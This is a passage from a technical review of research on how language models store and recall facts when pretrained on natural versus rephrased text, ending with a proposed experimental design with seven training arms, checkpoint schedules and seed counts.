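Jang and colleagues used activation patching to find where retrieval failed. They took the statement-only copy's internal state at the last token of "The capital of X is" and inserted it at the last token of the list prompt. This raised accuracy from zero to 96.3 percent, while replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. The fact was therefore in the weights, but the end of the prompt had failed to trigger its retrieval. In the biography experiments, by contrast, the attribute was missing from the internal state at the person's name. A benchmark score doesn't distinguish these failures, but question-and-answer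 text might fix the first and varied descriptions might fix the second.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), another study of pretrained models, also casts doubt on Allen-Zhu and Li's warning that a model may never be able to retrieve facts it has memorized word for word. The models first memorized facts by rote, then were trained briefly on 50 facts per relation with a meaningful prompt. They could then answer prompts about another 50 facts that they had only memorized. These models had already learned from natural text what it means to be born somewhere or to lead a company, so they may have needed only to link the memorized facts to that knowledge.

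Varying the text still affects how precisely models learn a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on repeated statements of a fact with training on a mixture of restatements, questions and implications, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring after repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. The models trained on repeated statements often had an approximate answer but couldn't apply the fact precisely.

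### Real documents and large batches

Invented capitals and biographies are much simpler than most web pages. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the OLMo-2 models' training data ended. They trained these models for 100 more steps, mixing text about the new documents with general web text in every batch.

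They compared repeats of the originals, a rotation of the originals and nine paraphrases, and rewrites in three other genres: a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer exchange. All three genres count as rephrased text here because each rewrite has a source document. Every condition used the same number of tokens about the documents. The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which resumed its original pretraining with its original settings. The log probability measures how well the model completes statements close to the source's wording, and values nearer zero are better.

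| Text about the new documents | Log probability of stated facts | Multiple choice, stated facts | Multiple choice, inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and other genres | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Other genres only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

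Plain paraphrases were no better than repeats, but rewrites in other genres improved both kinds of multiple-choice answer. The model trained only on those rewrites scored highest on multiple choice and lowest, among the trained models, on completing statements close to the source. It would therefore rank last on a test that follows the original wording, although it seems to be the best at using the facts. Lee and colleagues checked whether the rewrites gave away the answers and found that the exact answer phrases appeared less often in them than in the originals or paraphrases.

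This result seems to contradict the biography experiments, in which five wordings made a large difference. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement among earlier studies to batch size. In a smaller test with six documents and batches of 64 sequences, the model improved for about 20 exposures to the originals, then overfitted and got worse, while with paraphrases it kept improving for about 40. At a batch size of 256, repeats did nearly as well as paraphrases on inference questions, probably because each update contained more general text, which limits overfitting.

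Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 and found large gains from paraphrasing, while Chang and colleagues (2024) used batches of 2,048 and found that it made factual learning worse. The smaller batches could explain Allen-Zhu and Li's gains, but so could other differences between the studies. Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch, showed the model each person hundreds of times, and used paraphrases that also changed the order of the facts.

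The advantage from the other genres also depended on model size. It was small for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, appeared at 7 billion parameters, and increased with model size up to 32 billion. A comparison of natural and rephrased text that uses only small models could therefore miss an effect on recall.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the feed-forward weights changed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the other genres changed the middle and final layers more than repeated originals did, but changed layers 16 to 24 less. The 1-billion-parameter model did not show this pattern. Without ablation or patching, these measurements can't show that the model recalls facts through a different mechanism.

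### How the recall circuit forms

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked factual recall throughout training. They adapted the invented biographies so that models never saw the same one twice, and tested recall of facts about each person with sentence templates the model hadn't seen for that person. To do well, a model therefore had to learn the facts and not just the wording. Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

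Learning happened in three stages. The models first learned how common each attribute value was, such as which cities occurred most often. Their loss then plateaued at the level expected from these frequencies alone. They began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people, and the stages also appeared with other model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates.

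Zucchet and colleagues argue that the attention part of the recall circuit forms during the plateau. To predict a person's birthplace, a model has to move information from the person's name to the position where it predicts the answer. Until some attention head attends to the name, the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and does little to improve what the feed-forward layers store about that person.

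They tested this with a method they call attention patching, which differs from ordinary activation patching because it lasts for a whole training run:

1. They trained a reference model and saved it at several points.
2. They started training a new model from random weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those that one of the saved models produced on the same text.
3. They repeated this with other saved models and compared how quickly the new models learned.

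Attention patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau. Patterns from very early in training (steps 500 and 1,000) were worse than those of an untrained model. At that point the reference model attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "born in", and little to names. Its attention to names rose during the plateau.

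This is good causal evidence that attention limits the speed of learning in this task. It also suggests defining the emergence point of factual recall as the end of the plateau. But that point depends on how many people or things the corpus describes and how often it mentions each one. If textbook-style text describes fewer of them than a web crawl, recall could emerge earlier for that reason alone. Rephrasing every page once should leave their number nearly unchanged.

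### Uneven fact frequencies

In natural text, some people appear far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues varied this imbalance by giving the person with frequency rank $k$ the probability

$$p(k) = \frac{k^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j^{-\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people. If $\alpha = 0$, everyone is equally common. With 10,000 people and $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common person appears about 630 times as often as the least common one, and the top 1 percent of people account for about a fifth of all biographies.

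The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. The people who appear most often probably give the model enough examples to form the attention circuit, which then works for everyone else. Once the circuit exists, an even distribution is better, because the model learns slowly about people who appear rarely. Starting with a small group and later switching to the whole population combined both advantages and left the model with more knowledge at the end.

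Rephrasing can alter these frequencies if developers don't apply it evenly. A corpus with five rewrites of each highly rated page and no rewrites of other pages will mention the subjects of the highly rated pages more often. If a model trained on it recalls facts sooner, either the new frequencies or the new wording could explain the change. Zucchet and colleagues suggest using synthetic data early in pretraining, since the final model retains little from training before the end of the plateau. They haven't tested this on a natural corpus.

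### When varied contexts help and when they slow learning

Varied contexts also have a drawback. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained four-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which each of 100 facts is a pair of tokens and the other tokens come from one of ten templates. Templates can differ in the statistics of these other tokens, the positions of the fact tokens, or both. If a fact appears in three templates during training, the researchers use the other seven to test whether the model can recall it in a new context.

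All the models eventually recalled facts in familiar templates, but they generally took longer when each fact appeared in more templates. The delay was small when the templates differed only in position. The benefit of variety for recall in new templates depended on how the templates differed. For some structures, a model trained with very little variety never learned to recall facts in new contexts, however long it trained. A moderate amount of variety worked best for short training runs, and high variety worked best for longer ones.

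Paraphrases could therefore appear to harm recall in a comparison that stops early, but help it in a longer run of the same two arms. This might partly explain why studies of paraphrase disagree, although the artificial task uses only three background tokens and can't be used to predict when the order would reverse in a real corpus.

Behnia and colleagues also looked for the part of the model responsible for poor recall in new contexts. They took the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding layer, which turns vectors back into token scores, from a model trained on varied data. Giving both layers to a model otherwise trained on data with little variety improved its recall, but neither layer was enough alone. Zucchet and colleagues traced slow learning to attention, but they always used varied biographies. Attention may limit how soon a model starts to recall facts,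 while these outer layers affect whether recall extends to new contexts.

### A theory of extraction

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, give a mathematical explanation of why fine-tuning on some facts can help a model recall others. Their simplified transformer has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. It first learns each fact as a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. Different phrases, such as "was born in" and "hails from", can express the same relation. Fine-tuning then teaches it to answer from the subject and a question marker alone.

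In their analysis, the model stores the answer under both the subject and the phrase. Fine-tuning makes the question marker activate the phrases that go with the fine-tuning facts. The model can then retrieve a fact it wasn't fine-tuned on if the marker also activates a phrase under which it stored that fact. The main condition is therefore that the fine-tuning facts together cover enough of the phrases in the pretraining text.

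Let $|\mathcal{R}|$ be the number of possible phrases, $K$ the number the model saw for each fact, and $n$ the number of facts in fine-tuning. Extraction can fail when $nK$ is no larger than roughly $|\mathcal{R}|$. A simple count shows why. If each fact comes with a random selection of phrases, the expected share that fine-tuning leaves uncovered is

$$\left(1 - \frac{K}{|\mathcal{R}|}\right)^{n}$$

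With 50 phrases and 50 fine-tuning facts, about 36 percent of the phrases remain uncovered if the model saw one phrase per fact during pretraining, but only 0.5 percent if it saw five. Paraphrasing in pretraining therefore reduces how much fine-tuning is needed. Xu and Chen's experiments with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B support the predicted trends.

The condition can't explain the main failure in the biography experiments. Fine-tuning covered 50,000 people, and each kind of sentence had only about 50 templates, so nearly every template would have appeared hundreds of times. The model still correctly answered only 9.7 percent of questions about the other people. In Xu and Chen's model, only the subject and the phrase are informative in the text before an answer. A real biography also contains earlier attributes, and the probes suggest that the model linked later attributes to those instead of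 the name. Covering the phrases may be necessary, but it isn't enough when the training text lets a model predict attributes without using the subject.

### Recall in different model families

If the training text affects where models store facts, the effect might appear in existing models trained on different data. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject of a prompt to make the right answer less likely, then restored the clean output of one component at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

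In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as in the standard account. In Qwen models, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its R1 model. They mostly kept the pattern of their original models.

Another test in the study suggests a smaller difference between the Qwen and LLaMA families. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's state but corrupted the most important attention or feed-forward layer. Corrupting the feed-forward layer reduced the effect by 84 percent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 89 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B, compared with 8 and 11 percent for the attention layer. The researchers argue that information can bypass a single attention layer, so they also disabled five consecutive layers at a time. Blocking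 early attention then reduced the number of subject-related words among Qwen's top predictions. Feed-forward layers therefore matter in both families, and the evidence that attention plays a special role in Qwen depends on the test.

There are exceptions within families too. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B. One of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

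Choe and colleagues looked for an architectural explanation, but the families could not be separated by number of attention heads, feed-forward layer size, attention type or vocabulary size alone. LLaMA and Qwen, for example, use the same type of attention. The pattern also remained when every subject was a single token. A combination of settings could still explain it.

Training data might also explain the difference, but the study didn't test this. DatologyAI named Qwen-2.5 among the models whose developers reported using or benefiting from rephrased text. However, the families also differ in languages, subject mix, number of training tokens and optimizer settings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of synthetic data. The DeepSeek models suggest that further training on another model's output usually doesn't move recall to different components, but this is weak evidence about pretraining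 from random weights.

### Ten paraphrases, ten copies and ten documents

Better recall after training on rephrased text might come from different wording or simply from reading the fact more often. Suppose a page about the Harrow Street bridge gives the date of its lifting gear. Three ways of providing ten passages about it would change a model's exposure as follows:

| Training text | Times the model reads the date | Wordings of the date | Surrounding facts |
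|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the page | 10 | 1 | The same each time |
| Ten rephrased versions of the page | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | Mostly the same |
| Ten separate pages about the bridge | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | Mostly different |

If the rephrased versions give better recall than the copies, the new wording or order is a likely reason. If the separate pages give even better recall, their other facts about the bridge may have helped. Comparing ten rephrased versions with a single copy would leave the cause unclear, because one model would have trained on the date up to ten times as often as the other.

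In Yu and Xiong's experiment, the natural-text model read each page four times, while the mixed-text model read each page twice and its rewrite twice. If the rewrites kept every fact, both models saw each fact four times, but the mixed-text model saw it in two wordings. The experiment is therefore a reasonable comparison for factual recall, although Yu and Xiong measured benchmark scores, not whether the models remembered particular facts.

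Copies also teach the model the exact wording. To measure memorization, researchers often give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest. A model trained on ten copies may do this perfectly but fail to answer a question about the bridge, while one trained on ten rewrites may answer the question but fail to reproduce the passage. A completion test that uses the source's wording can therefore make copies look better for factual recall than they are.

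### Near-copies already in the corpus

Counting only exact copies of a sequence can understate a model's exposure to it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, among sequences that occur exactly 32 times in the Pile, 10 percent had more than 32 additional near-copies, which differ by only a few tokens. An exact count for these sequences would be 32, although the model had read almost the same text more than 64 times. The true number could be higher, because the search covered only sequences that themselves had exact duplicates.

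*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a near-copy of a training passage should count as training data when researchers test for memorization. In a comparison of natural and rephrased text, a passage that researchers hold out of the natural corpus might have a near-copy among the rewrites, so a model trained on the rewrites would already have seen it. A thorough paraphrase wouldn't count as a near-copy, but it would still expose the model to the fact again.

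### Why equal numbers of repeats have unequal effects

The effect of ten exposures can also depend on when they happen. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. Random bits have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As training went on, the models needed fewer exposures to memorize a new sequence, and the largest one-layer model eventually memorized some after a single exposure.

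They estimate that the amount memorized per training step grows as

$$r(t) \propto t^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ between about 2 and 6. At the lower value, a presentation at step 20,000 has four times the effect of one at step 10,000. Real text is far from random, so these numbers won't carry over directly. But if the direction is the same, an arm that receives its rephrased text late in training could recall more from the same number of exposures.

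Nguyen and colleagues also replaced all the sequences halfway through training. The model forgot the old ones, but combining its new attention weights with its old feed-forward weights restored some of its memory of them. They attribute this to attention learning a reusable way to identify a sequence, while the feed-forward layers store its content. Zucchet and colleagues describe a similar division, in which the attention circuit forms first and the model then learns individual facts faster. Factual recall and text memorization may therefore share components, and disabling those components could damage both.

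In natural text, some passages also need more repeats than others. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia models can reproduce for at least 32 tokens. In Pythia-1B, the loss on passages that occur more than five times in the training data separated from the loss on comparable passages the model didn't memorize after 256 steps. For passages that occur at most five times, this happened after about 1,000 steps. Both points are within the first 1 percent of training.

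To explain why some passages need repetition, the team compared directions in the space of weights. For a memorized passage $x$ and a training update $u$, they calculated the cosine between $u$ and the gradient $g_x$ of the loss on $x$:

$$\cos(g_x, u) = \frac{g_x \cdot u}{\lVert g_x\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

Here $u$ is the amount subtracted from the weights, so a positive value means that the update makes the passage easier to predict. Updates from the passage itself had values of 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized passages, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and about 0.18 for passages the model didn't memorize. Updates from other training text tended to have negative values for the frequent passages and values near zero for the rare ones. Training on other text thus gradually erased the model's memory of the frequent passages, and repeats restored it.

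These measurements are approximate because they come from 32 passages in each group and from simulated updates at saved checkpoints. They suggest that part of the effect of repeated text is to repair earlier learning. Eichin and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, but the same calculation could measure how much an update on a paraphrase helps the model predict the original page. If it helps almost as much as an update on another copy, the paraphrase is close to a repeat for that model, even if the wording is very different.

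Evidence on how model size affects memorization is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models memorized random sequences after fewer presentations, as earlier work had found for natural text. Eichin and colleagues' results for Pythia contradict this, so an exposure count that works at one model size may not work at another.

### Reworded test questions

Rewriting can also put test questions into the training data in a form that standard searches for overlapping text miss. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on items with the same content as benchmark questions but different wording.

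Scores rose even for benchmark questions whose content wasn't in the fine-tuning data, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded items could raise these scores about as much as exact copies. Items on similar topics that didn't match a test question had no such effect, so familiarity with the topic doesn't explain the gain.

Removing benchmark questions by exact match can bias a comparison against natural text. Suppose a web page contains a benchmark question and its answer, and a generator rewrites the page. If researchers search both corpora for the question's exact words, they will remove the page from the natural corpus but may leave its rewrite in the rephrased one. The model trained on the rephrased corpus would then score higher on recall because it had seen the answer. Removing the page before the generator rewrites it would prevent this, but the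 generator could still reproduce a test question from its own training data.

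## Designing a direct comparison of mechanisms

The experiments described so far either train models on rewritten text and score them on benchmarks, or examine mechanisms in models trained on artificial or edited text. Sabry and Belz observe that researchers rarely study circuits and data rewriting together under matched compute. A limited search of preprints and the web found no study that compares the circuits of matched models trained from scratch, some on natural text and others on rephrased or textbook-style text.

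### The closest existing study

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of models given further training on model-written text and on natural text. They started from two existing models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained each for five rounds. In the synthetic lineage, each round used only text generated by the model from the previous round. In the control lineage, each round used a new slice of the Pile. The two lineages had the same token budget and optimizer settings.

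They compared the models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those features. They trained autoencoders on the original models and applied them unchanged to every later round. In Pythia, the reconstructions for the synthetic lineage got steadily worse relative to the control. In Gemma, the gap was small in layer 5, moderate in layer 12 and large in layer 19.

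When the team fine-tuned the autoencoders on each new model, most of this gap disappeared. They explain why with a simplified, linear autoencoder that keeps only some directions of the internal vectors. Let $P^{(0)}$ be the projection onto the best directions for the original model, $P^{(t)}$ the projection onto the best directions after round $t$, and $\Sigma^{(t)}$ the covariance of the vectors in that round. The extra error from using the old directions is

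$$S(t) = \operatorname{tr}\!\big[(P^{(t)} - P^{(0)})\,\Sigma^{(t)}\big] \ge 0$$

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the autoencoder keeps one direction. Its error is 1. If further training turns the vectors by 30 degrees, the old direction captures only 7 of the total variance of 10, so the error rises to 3. An updated autoencoder has an error of 1 again, so the new vectors are no harder to describe than the old ones, and the extra error of 2 comes from the outdated dictionary.

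In Pythia, fine-tuning the autoencoder restored only part of what was lost. Classifiers that used only the one, two or five most useful features still did worse on the synthetic lineage than on the control, while classifiers that used all the features did about equally well on both. The information was still present but had spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind.

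These results don't settle whether the two kinds of text produce different mechanisms. Both lineages started from trained models that already had their circuits, and the synthetic text was neither rephrased nor textbook-style. The synthetic lineages also became much worse at predicting natural text, with a final perplexity 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma, so the internal changes might only accompany worse prediction. Pythia's control lineage trained on Pythia's original training corpus. A lineage trained on a different natural corpus might also have drifted, but Gupte and colleagues did not train one. Each lineage also had only one training seed.

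### Seven arms

A direct comparison would train models from random weights and include arms to rule out the main rival explanations. The design below uses models with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion training tokens and five seeds per arm. Except in the raw web arm, all the text comes from one pool of filtered web pages. The design assumes that rewriting shortens a page by 30 percent.

| Arm | Training text | What it helps to rule out |
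|---|---|---|
| Raw web | Unfiltered pages | Shows how large an effect filtering has without any rewriting |
| Filtered web | Highly rated pages from the pool | Removes page quality as the explanation when compared with the rephrased arm |
| Rephrased web | Encyclopedia-style rewrites of pages from the pool, by generator A | The main test of rewriting |
| Textbook-style text | Chapters by generator A on topics from the same pages | Shows whether an effect of rephrased text requires keeping the source's content |
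| Half-and-half mixture | Each page once in its original form and once rewritten | Separates the presence of synthetic text from the absence of natural text |
| Verbatim repeats | Each page twice in its original form | Removes repeated exposure as the explanation for a benefit of the mixture |
| Second generator | Rewrites of the same pages with the same prompt, by a generator from another family | Removes the habits of generator A as the explanation |

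The main comparison is between filtered web text and rephrased web text. The mixture has equal numbers of original pages and rewrites, but the rewrites are shorter, so it contains about 11.8 billion tokens of original pages and 8.2 billion of rewrites. In the repeats arm, the model trains twice on the same 10 billion tokens of pages, which shouldn't harm it much. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same data were nearly as good as new data.

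The main rephrased arm uses encyclopedia-style text because question-and-answer rewrites would also give the model practice with questions. In experiments with 10,000 invented people, *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) found that a model trained on biographies and questions together answered new questions much better than one trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards. A question-and-answer arm would be a useful addition, but a gain in recall there could come from practice with the test format.

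A well-funded academic group could run an experiment of this size. Each run would take about 270 hours on one A100 GPU at a sustained $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, which is a realistic rate. The 35 runs would take about 9,300 GPU hours, less than a tenth of what Kang and colleagues used. On a smaller scale, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained GPT-2 small on several corpora, with five seeds for each, to compare the models' representations with brain data.

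### Tokens, documents or loss

The number of operations needed to train a transformer is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times 10^{9} \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$$

If the architecture is fixed, training on the same number of tokens takes the same number of operations, but the amount of content can differ. At 0.7 rewritten tokens per source token, 20 billion rewritten tokens come from $20/0.7 \approx 28.6$ billion source tokens, so the rephrased arm would cover 43 percent more pages than the filtered arm.

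| What is equal | Filtered arm | Rephrased arm | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and operations | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens | The rephrased arm covers 43 percent more source text |
| Source documents | 20 billion tokens | 14 billion tokens | The rephrased arm gets 30 percent fewer operations |
| Loss | Training until a chosen loss | Training until the same loss | The arms may differ in both tokens and documents |

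Holding total compute fixed, rather than only the amount of natural-language training, can reverse a comparison's conclusion. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examined training a model on artificial sequences before any natural language. Adding this phase to a fixed amount of natural-language training could help if that amount was small. When total compute was equal, spending all of it on natural language worked as well or better, even when the natural corpus had only 100 million distinct tokens and the model had to train on it several times.

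A study of mechanisms should mainly compare models trained on the same number of tokens. Induction heads form after a certain amount of training, so a model with 30 percent fewer updates would be at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to its text. But with equal tokens, the rephrased model covers more source pages, and any gain might come from the extra content. This is a serious possibility because simple summaries accounted for much of the benefit in DatologyAI's BeyondWeb experiments. Researchers can check it without further full runs if both models go through the source pages in the same order, because the rephrased model's checkpoint at 14 billion tokens will then have covered the same pages as the filtered model's checkpoint at 20 billion.

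That check requires a suitable learning-rate schedule. Kang and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve throughout training, so a checkpoint taken at 70 percent of a run isn't comparable with a finished model. A constant learning rate avoids this problem, because researchers can take any checkpoint and finish training it with a short decay.

Researchers can also use the same checkpoints to compare the models at equal loss. They should measure loss on held-out samples of both natural and synthetic text, since each model has an advantage on the kind it was trained on.

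The generator's compute should count when a developer wants the best model for a given budget, but not when a researcher wants to know how a text affects a model's circuits. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a generator with 7 billion parameters that reads 28.6 billion tokens and writes 20 billion would need about $6.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, more than five times as many as one training run. If the filtered arm got the same total compute, including the generator's, it could train on about 133 billion tokens. That would skew a study of circuits, because the filtered arm would have over six times as many training steps in which to form them. Researchers should still report the generator's compute, so that readers don't mistake a result about mechanisms for one about efficiency.

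### Checkpoints and training settings

All arms should share one tokenizer, batch size, context length, optimizer and warm-up. Kang and colleagues did this with the Llama 3 tokenizer, contexts of 4,096 tokens and batches of about 1 million tokens. Their warm-up lasted for the first 10 percent of each run. In a run of 20 billion tokens, that warm-up would last 2 billion tokens, and induction heads would probably start to form while the learning rate was still rising.

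With 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, the timing law from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that heads begin to form after about 0.34 billion tokens, or 650 updates. The fitted exponent implies a constant of about 574,000 in this law, but the paper's text rounds it to 750,000, which would move the prediction to 0.45 billion tokens. The checkpoints therefore have to cover a wider period than either value suggests. A warm-up of 200 updates would end at about 0.1 billion tokens, before either predicted starting point.

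Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints over the first billion tokens. Theirs were closely spaced at first but 0.1 billion tokens apart by the end, a gap almost a third as long as the predicted time to emergence in this experiment. A better schedule here would be:

- every 0.02 billion tokens up to 1 billion, which gives 50 checkpoints
- every 0.1 billion tokens from there to 3 billion, which gives 20 more
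- every 1 billion tokens until the end of the run, which gives another 17

Researchers can measure prefix-matching scores during training without saving the model, so they could take these measurements even more often early in training with little overhead. Ablation and patching require saved checkpoints. Large batches make such a dense schedule harder to keep, because emergence comes after fewer updates. For the batches Yang and colleagues used, 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the law predicts emergence after only about 200 updates.

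A comparison should measure both behaviour and mechanism at each checkpoint, because one can change before the other. Barez and colleagues describe a study of masked language models, which fill in missing words. In that study, attention to syntactic structure emerged before scores on a grammar test improved.

Differences in document length can also confound the comparison. If the average web page has 1,000 tokens and the average rewrite has 700, a context of 2,048 tokens holds about two pages but almost three rewrites. The two arms would then give induction heads different opportunities to copy from one document into another. Preventing attention between documents removes these opportunities but leaves the rephrased model with shorter usable contexts. Kang and colleagues adapted WRAP's prompts to produce longer rewrites, which narrows the difference. Researchers could also train one extra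 pair of models on documents cut into pieces of equal length and check whether a difference in induction heads persists.

### Planted facts

To compare factual recall, researchers need to know exactly how many times each fact appears in the training data. They can invent facts and plant them in every arm, which also keeps the generator's own knowledge out of the test.

One workable design uses 4,000 invented places, companies and people, split into four groups of 1,000. Facts about the first group appear 4 times during training, and facts about the others appear 16, 64 and 256 times. This takes 340,000 short pages, which at 300 tokens each make up about half a percent of the training text.

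The natural arm needs planted pages that people wrote, but writing 340,000 pages for one experiment is impractical. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides web-style documents about invented events, with matching questions. The questions are a useful model for the tests, but the documents are unsuitable for the natural arm because a language model wrote them. A better option is to take real pages about obscure subjects and replace the names, dates and places with invented ones. The generator then rewrites the altered pages like any others.

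A fact with 16 mentions would appear as follows:

- on 16 different pages in the filtered arm
- in the rewrites of those 16 pages in the rephrased arm
- on 8 pages and in their 8 rewrites in the mixture
- on 8 pages, each read twice, in the repeats arm

For textbook-style text, researchers put the fact in the outline given to the generator. In every synthetic arm, they have to check that each passage contains its fact and replace any that doesn't. They should also report how often facts were lost, since this loss is one way rewriting affects a model.

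The mentions should be spread evenly over training, because models forget. If one arm had its mentions late in training, it would appear to recall better for that reason alone. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured forgetting with 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in a batch with one containing a 194-token passage. Different models received different passages, and some received none. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a fluent passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one, by about 0.04 nats of loss per token, in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the team could no longer detect the difference. Behnia and colleagues describe an earlier study with a similar result, in which knowledge built up through many small updates and faded unless the fact appeared again in training.

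*Hubble* (2025), a set of released models whose training data had texts inserted at controlled rates and times, would let researchers try out their tests of recall and memorization before training their own models. They can use its checkpoints to find, for instance, how many times a fact must be mentioned before patching gives a clear result.

### Prompts and circuit searches

Each planted fact needs test prompts in at least two styles, such as a casual forum question and an encyclopedia sentence. No prompt should repeat the wording of a training page. Memorization of the planted pages needs a separate test.

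Researchers should compare recall circuits only on facts that the models know about equally well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) located recall in four models by restoring internal states after corrupting the subject, and noted that the location tends to look sharper for facts a model is confident about. If the rephrased model assigned a probability of 0.9 to the right answers and the filtered one only 0.4, recall could look more concentrated in the rephrased model even if both used the same mechanism. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping facts by the probability of the right answer and comparing the models within each group.

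Researchers should repeat the circuit search with new prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran three searches for each of five word-frequency conditions in three Pythia models. Of the connections that seemed specific to one condition, 87 to 89 percent turned up in only one of the three searches, while 60 to 82 percent of those shared by all five conditions turned up in all three. Likewise, a connection found only in the model trained on rephrased text may be a product of the search. Researchers should also test each circuit on the prompts used to find the other, as Rai, Geva and Yao did with variants of a task.

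For induction, random tokens are enough to find the heads, but the ablation should use real text in both styles. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used artificial sequences to identify four induction heads in OLMoE, then disabled them on web text at positions where induction could predict the next token. Disabling them lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much as disabling random heads in the same layers.

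### How many seeds

Suppose a measure, such as the emergence point, varies between seeds with a standard deviation $s$, and each of two arms has $n$ seeds. The difference between the arms' averages then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the usual 5 percent level needs a difference of about 1.96 standard errors. To reach that level 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect is therefore about

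$$\Delta \approx 2.8 \times s \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

With five seeds, this gives 1.8 standard deviations. The approximation is optimistic for so few seeds, because it treats $s$ as known when researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs. An exact calculation uses the non-central t-distribution:

| Seeds per arm | Approximate smallest detectable difference | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 standard deviations | 3.1 |
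| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Speck and Shepard compared two arms seed by seed, with eight seeds each, and report an exact smallest detectable difference of 1.16 standard deviations. The rule of thumb for such a paired design, $2.8/\sqrt{n}$, gives 0.99.

Five seeds are enough to compare when induction heads form. Even with a standard deviation of 16 percent, the highest Aoyama and colleagues found, the experiment could detect a shift of about a third and would easily detect a doubling. Causal reliance and recall may vary much more across seeds, and nobody has measured this variation for models trained on rephrased text, so a pilot would help. Each of Speck and Shepard's runs took 9.8 hours, so two arms with eight seeds each would take about 160 hours on similar hardware.

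Giving both arms the same starting weights is unlikely to make the comparison much more sensitive. It could help by cancelling differences due to those weights, but in Speck and Shepard's experiment it added almost no sensitivity on their main measure, even though the paired runs were identical up to step 200. Models that read different text from the first step are even less likely to benefit.

Adding seeds also can't show whether a result holds for other generators. Training ten seeds on one generator's rewrites gives a precise estimate of the effect of that generator's text. Training five seeds on each of two generators' rewrites takes the same amount of training compute and shows whether the effect depends on the generator, though two generators are still a very small sample.

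Seven arms make 21 possible pairs, and each pair can be compared on several measures. About one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance. Researchers should therefore choose one main comparison for induction heads and one for recall, and publish the choice before training begins. Speck and Shepard fixed a single main comparison in this way. Correcting for two comparisons instead of one raises the smallest detectable difference by about 10 percent.

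### Predictions that could fail

The evidence from repetition, paraphrase and recall experiments leads to predictions that this design could refute.

| Measure | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
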